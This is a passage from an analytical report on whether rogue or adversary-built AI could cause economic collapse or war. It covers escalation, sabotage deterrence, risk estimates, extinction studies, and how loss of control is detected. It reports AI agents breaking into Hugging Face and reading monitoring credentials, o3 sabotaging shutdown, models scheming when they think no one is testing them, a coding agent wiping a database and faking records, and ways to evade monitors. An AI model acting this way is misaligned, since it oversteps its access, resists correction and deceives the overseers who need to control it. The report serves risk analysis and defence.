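That sensitivity may also make the problem easier to fix. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes substantially reduced escalation, without retraining, in a wargame taken from an earlier study. Such changes could help an army that still controls its AI, but they would not help if a rogue AI could undo them.

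Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models decide on nuclear war. He expects them to have more influence on choosing targets, judging how far a crisis has escalated and communicating with the other side. His results suggest that officials should not assume a model will be cautious in these roles.

### Taking over weapons

An AI could launch a nuclear missile directly only by sending an order that the crew accepted as genuine or by bypassing the crew. American crews check a launch order against codes kept in a safe, and at least two people must act together to fire. An AI cannot copy a code over a network if the code exists only on paper. Fearon suggests protecting military communications in a similar way, with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have.

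States have come close to automating retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to people who worked on it, officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

Drones, warships and air defences are more exposed because they often depend on networks, and some can select targets by themselves. An AI that got into one of these systems could fire on another country's forces. But a single misdirected weapon might not start a war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. The missile killed nobody, Pakistan did not retaliate, and India admitted the mistake two days later.

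India could explain what had happened and promise to prevent a repeat, but a government that had lost control of its weapons to an AI could not make that promise. If the weapons kept firing, the other side might decide to destroy the weapons even if it believed the explanation.

Fear of hacking could also make war less likely. Fearon points out that if each side suspects the other has secretly hacked its military computers, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work. This would restrain leaders who were considering starting a war, but not an AI that already controlled some of the weapons.

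In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the leaders of the United States and China. It is a political commitment that is not legally binding, and it set up no inspections to check compliance. Biden left office two months later, so on the American side it now depends on his successors. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, was not part of the agreement.

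The following month, the US Congress adopted a similar principle in a defence law. The law says that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

These commitments reduce the risk that a machine will order a launch. They do much less about false warnings or bad advice, because a president who acts on a false alarm still controls the decision. To address that danger, states would also have to agree on how to keep AI from corrupting warning data, and compliance would be difficult to verify without revealing how their warning systems work.

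### Attacking a rival's AI project

A state might go to war over an AI that has not yet done any harm. If its leaders believed that a rival was about to build an AI far more capable than theirs, or to lose control of it, they might bomb the rival's data centres or sabotage its computers while they still could. Mueller considers such a preventive attack the route to war most relevant to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do a broad range of complex tasks better than people and can improve itself.

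A simplified version of the decision has five parts. Let q be the chance that the rival's project will cause a disaster, L the loss if it does, and s the chance that an attack would prevent it. Let w be the chance that the attack starts a war, and W the cost of that war. A leader who compares only these risks will attack if:

s × q × L > w × W

Suppose that the disaster and the war would each cause 100 units of harm, and that an attack has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the disaster and a 10 per cent chance of starting the war. A leader who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster will not attack, because the attack would prevent 6 units of expected harm and cause 10. If fear raises that estimate to 50 per cent, the expected benefit rises to 15 units, and attacking looks worthwhile.

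Mueller describes three ways to prevent such an attack, and each changes a different part of this calculation. Protecting or hiding AI facilities lowers the chance that the attack will succeed. In the example, halving that chance would reduce the benefit from 15 to 7.5, so even the frightened leader would not attack. Threats of retaliation give the attacker more to lose, but they are less convincing against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance, such as openness about AI projects or an agreement to share the technology, makes the rival's success look less dangerous.

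Leaders base this calculation on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, that won't reassure a government convinced that its rival's AI can find them all. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state in this position might feel it has to strike first. He thinks rapid competition increases the danger because it also encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster but more open race might be safer.

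There are precedents for both attack and restraint. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without starting a wider war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Mueller notes that China might have no interest in attacking American AI projects, because it could let the United States pay for new discoveries and then copy them.

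### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to use the threat of such attacks to slow the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a system they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would know this, so none would try.

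Sabotage could escalate from secret operations that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making these steps clear in advance, so that a state does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres away from cities and giving rivals more information about AI projects. They think a standoff is likely anyway, because states would try to stop a rival from gaining overwhelming power, and they intend these measures to make it less dangerous.

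The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that the comparison is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first. His essay builds on a critique he co-wrote, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

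Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM can answer that a saboteur might need to ruin only one important training run. But that would probably only delay the targeted state's AI program, and a state that expects only a delay may keep going.

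It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Mazarr expects advanced AI to emerge through many small steps, with no obvious point at which it becomes an emergency. Vague threats can still deter, and NATO never said exactly what would make it use nuclear weapons. But AI progress happens inside computers, so it is harder to see than an invasion. One possible trigger is AI systems doing AI research without people, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider especially dangerous. Companies can automate research one task at a time, however, so a rival might not know when they had reached that point.

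Secret projects would make this problem worse. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity, and spies could report on the people who work there. But it is harder to tell from outside what a data centre is used for. A state might also finish its AI before anyone noticed, and then use it to block sabotage. Mazarr thinks this possibility would encourage states to race faster.

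His most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Each side would search the other's projects for signs of danger, and either might attack because of a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that escalation becomes more likely when a victim cannot tell who attacked it. If a company's training run failed because of a software fault or a rogue AI, its government might blame a rival that had openly threatened sabotage.

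Clear steps and remote data centres would reduce this danger only if the victim recognised that an attack was limited. The reply that states will sabotage one another anyway is also uncertain. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect gradual competition, not an approaching moment of decisive defeat. If so, a public threat of sabotage could make China start to fear such a defeat.

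### Preparing to ride out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different strategy, focused on surviving the arrival of advanced AI. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

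The strategy draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A rival has less reason to attack American data centres if doing so would achieve little. If the United States can cope with a rival's new weapons, it also has less reason to panic when it falls behind. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want to protect them.

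Mazarr's own proposal is similar but adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he would also improve intelligence about AI progress and prepare society for accidents with AI or attacks by criminals and terrorists, which he thinks are more likely than a sudden grab for global power.

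Resilience has a clear advantage over deterrence if the threat is a rogue AI, because it can help whether or not anyone controls the attacker. Deterrence might persuade a government to be more careful with its AI, but it will not stop an AI that has already escaped.

Measures that stop an enemy from shutting down data centres, such as spreading computers over many sites and adding backup power, could also make it harder to stop a rogue AI running on those computers. The owners would need a reliable way to shut down their own machines that neither an enemy nor the AI could use or disable.

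## How plausible the scenarios are

Nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that a rogue AI will cause an economic collapse or a catastrophic war. The early steps have already happened on a small scale, since AI agents have broken into organisations that nobody told them to attack. But no AI has taken the last steps of keeping a country's essential services down for months or doing something that led a government to go to war.

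### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that an economic collapse needs five things to happen in order. An AI comes to act against people, gets the means to do large-scale damage, and disables essential services. Defenders then fail to contain it, and the services stay down for months. The chance of a collapse by this route is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₁ is the chance of the first step, and each later p is the chance of its step if all the earlier ones have happened. If every p is 50 per cent, P is about 3 per cent. If every p is 80 per cent, P is about 33 per cent. A moderate disagreement about each step therefore becomes a tenfold disagreement about P.

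In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. He gave a 65 per cent chance that people would be able to build sufficiently capable AI by 2070, and an 80 per cent chance that they would then have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40 per cent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones, and a 65 per cent chance that unsafe ones would then cause more than $1 trillion of damage. The product of these four numbers is about 14 per cent. Two further steps, ending in a permanent catastrophe for humanity, lowered his estimate to about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

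The 14 per cent figure is closer to the chance of an economic collapse, although $1 trillion is only about 3 per cent of annual US output. All the inputs are one person's judgement. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents an online tree of possible routes to disaster. Readers can enter their own numbers and see which assumptions change their answer most.

### How the product can mislead

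One cause can affect every step in a scenario, but people often estimate each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps were independent. In a hypothetical five-step scenario, there is a 50 per cent chance that a rogue AI is much more capable than the defenders. If it is, it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, and if not, 10 per cent. The average chance for each step is then 50 per cent. Multiplying those averages gives about 3 per cent, but the chance that all five steps succeed is about 30 per cent.

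The Federation of American Scientists uses a shorter chain, defining risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and warns that AI may increase all three. AI can make attackers more capable, add complicated software in which mistakes go unnoticed, and leave people less time to respond.

Success at one step can also make later steps harder. An AI that brings down a power grid cuts the electricity to many of the machines it runs on, and a large attack puts defenders on alert. If the first step has a 50 per cent chance of success and each success leaves only a 30 per cent chance at the next step, the chance that all five steps succeed is about 0.4 per cent.

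A scenario cannot be more likely than its least likely step, however the steps are related. If there is a 2 per cent chance that an AI will keep services down for months, the chance of a collapse by that route is at most 2 per cent, however many companies AI agents break into. Evidence about how long an AI can resist removal would therefore change the estimate more than another successful break-in would.

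Several unlikely routes to disaster can together pose a much larger risk than any one of them. If four independent routes each have a 3 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 per cent. The figure would be lower if the routes overlapped, for example because the same safeguard blocked several of them.

Some routes do not fit the chain. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a gradual loss of human control with no attack or dramatic moment. AI could replace people in decisions, share decisions with them, or choose which options they see. He calls the last "agenda control", and it would be hard to notice because people would never learn about the options the AI left out. A society that lost control this way would find it harder to stop a rogue AI, though it would not necessarily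 face one.

There may also be routes to collapse or war that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts cannot list the possible events. It recommends inventing detailed disaster scenarios, then estimating the losses and probabilities for each.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests using two numbers instead of one. "Belief" measures how far the evidence supports an outcome, and "plausibility" measures what remains possible after removing the evidence against it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published his brief, explains this with a six-sided die. Suppose someone knows that one side shows stars and two do not, but knows nothing about the other three. Belief in stars is then 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between them shows how much the person does not know.

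The same approach shows how uncertain an estimate for a five-step chain can be. If the evidence only narrows the probability of each step to between 20 and 80 per cent, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 33 per cent.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, one of the most detailed attempts to work out whether an AI could kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try to.

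RAND researchers examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet. They considered three ways AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might take control without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the researchers' conclusion that they "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear weapons.

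This conclusion rests mainly on the number of people and how widely they are spread. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, but even if an AI launched them all, they could not irradiate all the usable farmland. The resulting fires would also put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did. Vermeer still expects such a war to be cataclysmic.

The team could not rule out the other two routes, disease and extreme heating of the planet. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would have to combine several diseases and reach communities that had isolated themselves. Very powerful industrial greenhouse gases could heat the planet enough to make it uninhabitable, but the team was unsure how AI would help anyone do this. It also noted that an attacker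 might combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic.

The team found that an AI would need the same four things in all three scenarios, and that extinction would not happen by accident. The table compares these requirements with those of the other two outcomes. Only the extinction column comes from RAND.

| Requirement | Extinction | Economic collapse | Catastrophic war |
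|---|---|---|---|
| **An aim to cause the outcome** | Yes | No. The AI could be pursuing something else. | No. Leaders could misread what it did. |
| **Access to important physical systems** | Yes | Perhaps not, if it could disable payments for long enough. | Not if false data or bad advice led people to fight. |
| **The ability to run without people** | Yes | No. People would still run many power stations and data centres. | No |
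| **The ability to deceive people and avoid detection** | Yes | Probably, to survive attempts to remove it. | Useful, but an accident might be enough. |

Extinction is much harder to cause, partly because it allows no survivors. A war that killed 10 million people would be one of the worst disasters in history, yet more than 99.8 per cent of humanity would live through it. RAND's result for nuclear weapons is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI could start a nuclear war. Vermeer writes that his team deliberately excluded global catastrophes and societal collapse because it was interested only in extinction.

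Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI in control of society could order some people to kill others and would have unlimited time to finish. This is a reasonable challenge to RAND's confidence about extinction. But it assumes that people have already lost control permanently, so it adds little to the case for a collapse or war before then.

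### The international scientific assessment

In the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but "not at levels that would enable" it. They considered its likelihood uncertain and its severity potentially extreme. Experts who consider loss of control implausible argue that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

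Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. An AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. They wrote that models had shown relevant abilities in laboratories but usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and that no system could reliably combine those abilities over a long period in the real world.

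Later evidence has weakened parts of this assessment. Models can now work towards one goal for far longer, as the hardened-network tests showed, and the Hugging Face agents knowingly crossed limits outside a laboratory. The third condition has changed less, at least in British finance, where few firms let agents act freely. Nobody has yet shown an AI that can stay in defended networks for weeks while people try to remove it.

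An AI could also meet the second condition because someone wanted it to. Bengio and colleagues mention people who act from malice, who think humans should have less control over AI, or who become attached to an AI and want to free it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also warns that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Neither source establishes how common such people are.

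### What experts and forecasters expect

None of the main surveys includes a question on how likely a rogue AI is to cause an economic collapse or a war between major powers. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons.

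Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

Three other surveys are useful for comparison. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about disasters caused by AI. The institute published a separate survey on nuclear war in 2024. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and the results.

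| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert study**, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from AI weapons and cyberattacks, without new safeguards | 2030 | 21% (mean) |
| **Persuasion tournament**, 2022 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% (medians) |
| **AI researchers**, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
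| **Nuclear survey**, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people, whatever the cause | 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% (medians) |

The 21 per cent estimate for weapons and cyberattacks includes harms much smaller than an economic collapse. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3 per cent of America's annual output, and the 180-day halt in the earlier example would cost about 44 times as much. The estimate also includes attacks by people who stay in full control of their AI. Experts gave AI misalignment, which is closer to loss of control, about a 17 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. They thought practical, cost-effective safeguards could reduce this to 9 per cent, and the figure for weapons and cyberattacks to 12 per cent.

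Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people worried about AI may be more likely to take part in such a study. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes. The study finished before the main incidents of 2026.

Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. When *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event, the average answer was about 50 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. Superforecasters gave much lower numbers than experts, but they also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' models reached that standard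 in July 2025.

Public warnings are even harder to interpret. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI researchers, including some at Anthropic, acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that AI would kill all of humanity within a decade. That phrase could mean anything from a one-in-a-billion chance to near certainty.

### The sceptical case

Some sceptics think AI is mostly hype. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the "mirage" view, and says its supporters worry more about fraud, wasted investment and unreliable products. Other sceptics, who take a more detailed position, accept that AI is powerful but expect people to manage it as they managed electricity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

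Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between developing an AI capability and putting it to use. They expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people, just as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable AI cannot operate an electricity grid unless it has access, so an electricity company can limit what the AI is allowed to do, monitor it and keep a way to shut it down.

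Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI with dangerous aims would go unnoticed until it was given an important role. Companies give software more responsibility after it has worked well in smaller tasks, and an AI that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would probably fail at those tasks first. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative but do not rule it out. To counter deliberate misuse, they favour strengthening the defences of likely targets, because defenders can use the same AI to find their own weaknesses.

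They also reject attempts to put numbers on the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that extinction by AI is too different from past events for anyone to calculate its probability from history, and that no established theory provides another way to calculate it. This criticism applies somewhat less to economic collapse and war, because past cyberattacks, financial crises and false nuclear alarms provide partial evidence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argues for addressing more urgent harms from AI first.

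Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI should not control critical systems, and that an AI able to do almost everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how soon such an AI was likely to arrive.

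### Replies from recent evidence

People who expect rapid progress can point to recent forecasts that quickly went out of date. For example, models took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network much sooner than the institute had expected. If that pace continues, models may soon gain abilities they lack today.

Slow adoption also gives less protection against an AI that breaks in. A bank can take years to decide whether to let an AI move money, but an attacker can use AI against the bank without its approval. The agents that entered Hugging Face, for example, used access nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for AI that organisations choose to install, and weaker for AI built by adversaries.

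The incidents provide mixed evidence on whether dangerous behaviour will show up early. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in smaller ways first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But early failures help only if people recognise them and act, and OpenAI resumed testing without understanding what it had seen. The break-in followed within days.

A sceptic can reply that these incidents did little lasting damage, and that developers or the owners of the affected systems could stop them. Better isolation and narrower permissions, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would have prevented many of them. The incidents weaken the claim that agents will stay within their limits, but they are poor evidence that an AI could resist removal for months.

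### Which scenarios have the most support

The table ranks the four combinations of origin and harm by the evidence for them, not by how much damage they would do.

| Rank | Combination | Evidence for it | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Adversary-built AI causes economic collapse | Hostile groups have used AI against banks and other companies, and NotPetya caused billions of dollars of damage without AI. | An attack that keeps essential services down for months |
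| **2** | AI beyond its operators' control causes economic collapse | Agents have broken into outside organisations without instructions to do so. | Serious damage to an essential service, and survival while people try to remove the AI |
| **3** | Adversary-built AI causes catastrophic war | States already attack one another's networks and are adopting AI for military use. | A cyberattack that has led major powers to fight |
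| **4** | AI beyond its operators' control causes catastrophic war | False nuclear alarms have happened, and models have escalated in simulated crises. | Any known case of an uncontrolled AI affecting a military crisis |

An economic collapse caused by adversary-built AI is the most plausible scenario because attackers with the motive and some of the means already exist. A state could also remove most of the practical obstacles that an escaped AI would face. The main doubt is whether the attack could outlast efforts to repair the damage.

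There is unusually direct evidence of how an AI could get beyond its operators' control, because developers have documented how their own agents broke the rules. But those agents relied on their developers' computers and showed no sustained effort to damage an economy. The second- and third-ranked scenarios are close in plausibility, since a hostile state has better resources and a war could begin before anyone had time to remove the AI.

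Both kinds of war rank lower because leaders would have to decide to fight, and governments have been through decades of cyberattacks and several nuclear false alarms without doing so. An adversary-built AI ranks above an uncontrolled one because a hostile state might use it in a crisis already close to war, and the victim would have a real enemy to retaliate against. An uncontrolled AI would have to disrupt the right systems at a dangerous moment, and leaders would have to mistake the disruption for an enemy attack.

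The second combination could quickly become more plausible. An AI surviving for several weeks in networks that a competent security team was trying to clear would provide much of the missing evidence. The estimate for the fourth is harder to update, because a government that found an AI in its nuclear warning system would have strong reasons to keep the discovery secret.

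## Detecting a rogue AI and establishing who is behind an attack

A government whose power grid is failing needs to know whether an AI is involved and who or what is behind the attack. Security analysts call identifying the attacker "attribution". The evidence on both questions would be scattered among private companies, and some of it might be false.

### Who would notice first

The first sign of a rogue AI would probably appear inside one organisation. The table lists four that might notice such a sign, and what each would probably miss.

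| Observer | What it could see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| **AI developer** | Its agents' written reasoning, the tools they use and unexpected network traffic | Copies that run on other people's computers |
| **Cloud host** | Very large file transfers, heavy use of GPUs and payments from stolen cards | What the customer is using the machines for |
| **Bank or other target** | Strange logins, altered records and failed payments | Who is attacking, and whether other organisations have the same problem |
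| **Intelligence agency** | A rival state's plans, communications and AI projects | Most activity inside private networks at home |

Hugging Face, the target of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, was the first to notice it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used a language model to sort security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. Investigators then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions, most of which, Fortune reports, had failed. AI agents helped them separate real damage from decoy activity in hours instead of days.

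The investigators first tried commercial AI models, which refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an attack.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system had carried it out, but not which model the agents used or who was running them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies traced the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI found that agents had attacked its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and keys it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied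 that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

The two companies solved the case by comparing evidence, which a hostile state would not have shared. Even with this cooperation, people at first thought that one or two agents were responsible, until the independent investigation found about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

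An AI might also attack the tools defenders use to find it. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. An attacker with such credentials might be able to switch off some sensors or send false data to the people watching them.

### From an alert to a decision

Before an alert reaches a minister, a security analyst must take it seriously, the company's managers must decide to tell the authorities, and officials must recognise that it is more than a routine hack. OpenAI's warnings in June 2026 did not get past the first stage, when on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

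Companies often have little reason to pass a warning on. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that American policymakers often learn of serious incidents only when companies choose to disclose them. It cites Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, who points out that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders. If an AI misbehaves only inside its developer's network, the incident could therefore stay secret, even though the AI would be easiest to stop at that stage.

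*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, describes similar gaps. Experts do not agree on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection depends mainly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. Models may behave differently during tests, and anyone can modify a model with published weights without the developer knowing. There are also no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

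They recommend these steps to improve detection:

- Governments, developers and others should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.
- Developers and researchers should create standard tests for dangerous abilities and make them more reliable.
- Governments should get everyone involved to share more information, and should help track where large amounts of computing power are in use.

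Tracking computing power could help find a large undeclared AI project, but it would do little to detect a small model on a stolen household computer. The report also recommends that developers set clear rules for passing on a warning and rehearse them regularly.

Without agreed thresholds, officials can lose time deciding how serious an incident is. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France talked through an invented crisis and said what they would do. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its own model, because the government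 had no trustworthy way to check it.

### Seven warning indicators

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, try to give officials a common list of warning signs. Their method comes from Cold War intelligence analysts, who decided in advance which troop movements or military build-ups might precede an attack. An "indicator" is behaviour that would be worrying if it happened, and an "indication" is evidence that it has happened.

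The institute chose its indicators after four closed-door discussions between April and October 2025, interviews with AI researchers and engineers, and two tabletop exercises. The discussions included people from AI companies, universities and safety organisations. The table gives the seven indicators, with examples mostly from the institute's own work.

| Indicator | Meaning | Example or sign |
|---|---|---|
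| **Scheming** | The AI secretly pursues its own goal while seeming to obey. | Models took more covert actions when they did not realise they were in a test. |
| **Manipulation** | It exploits people who are easy to influence. | In an experiment, models learned to target the 2% of users who were vulnerable and treated the others normally. |
| **Deception** | It makes people believe something false. | The coding agent that wiped a company's database then created more than 4,000 fake user records. |
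| **Self-preservation** | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement. | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. |
| **Unauthorised resource acquisition** | It obtains access, tools or data that it is not allowed to have. | OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers. |
| **Goal misgeneralisation** | It learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere. | A game-playing AI learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where the coin had always been, and ignored coins in other places. |
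| **Model and behaviour drift** | Its behaviour gradually becomes less safe after release. | Its answers become less truthful, or it follows safety rules less often. |

The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 is normal operation. At Level 1, the worrying behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. At Level 4, the incidents are widespread and have done measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and attempts to restore it fail.

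The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) applied this scheme to the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's three break-ins during tests, and the fake identities that Mythos 5 created for the UK AI Security Institute. It rated them Level 2. But the February report also lists two or more indicators in the same system as a sign of Level 3. The August paper found two in the Hugging Face case and three in the case of the fake identities, so Level 3 seems to fit at least as well. If the scale's designers apply it this loosely, two governments could easily rate the same incident differently.

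The indicators are also less useful against an AI built by an adversary. An AI that obeys the hostile government that built it may show no sign of scheming or a mistaken goal, so defenders would have to detect it from its attacks or through spies.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that a future AI might escape control in a way that none of the seven indicators describes. They add that by Level 4, the AI may already be in use in many places and could act faster than people can respond. The institute therefore recommends monitoring AI continuously after release, because a single round of tests could miss changes in its behaviour.

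### False alarms

Continuous monitoring produces many alerts, and most will be false if real attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a developer's software checks 1 million agent runs a day, 10 of which involve a serious attempt to escape. The software catches 90 per cent of these attempts, but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless runs. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. After a few weeks, they may stop checking them closely.

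A second, independent check with the same accuracy would help a great deal. If staff investigate only the runs that both checks flag, they will have about 8 real alerts and 1 false one a day. But they will also miss about 2 of the 10 attempts instead of 1. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because an unusual but harmless run might set off both checks.

Mistakes at a national level do much more harm than wasting an analyst's time. A government that shut down a payment network because it mistook an ordinary software fault for a rogue AI would cause some of the damage it feared. But waiting for certainty would give a real rogue AI more time to spread.

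### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how American officials might handle this uncertainty in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). It ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a different group each time. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation from participants.

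The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. Participants had to say who they thought was behind the attack, how to respond and how to prevent another.

The second turn takes place a week later, when the government has confirmation that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want. Participants had to decide what to do next and review their first decisions.

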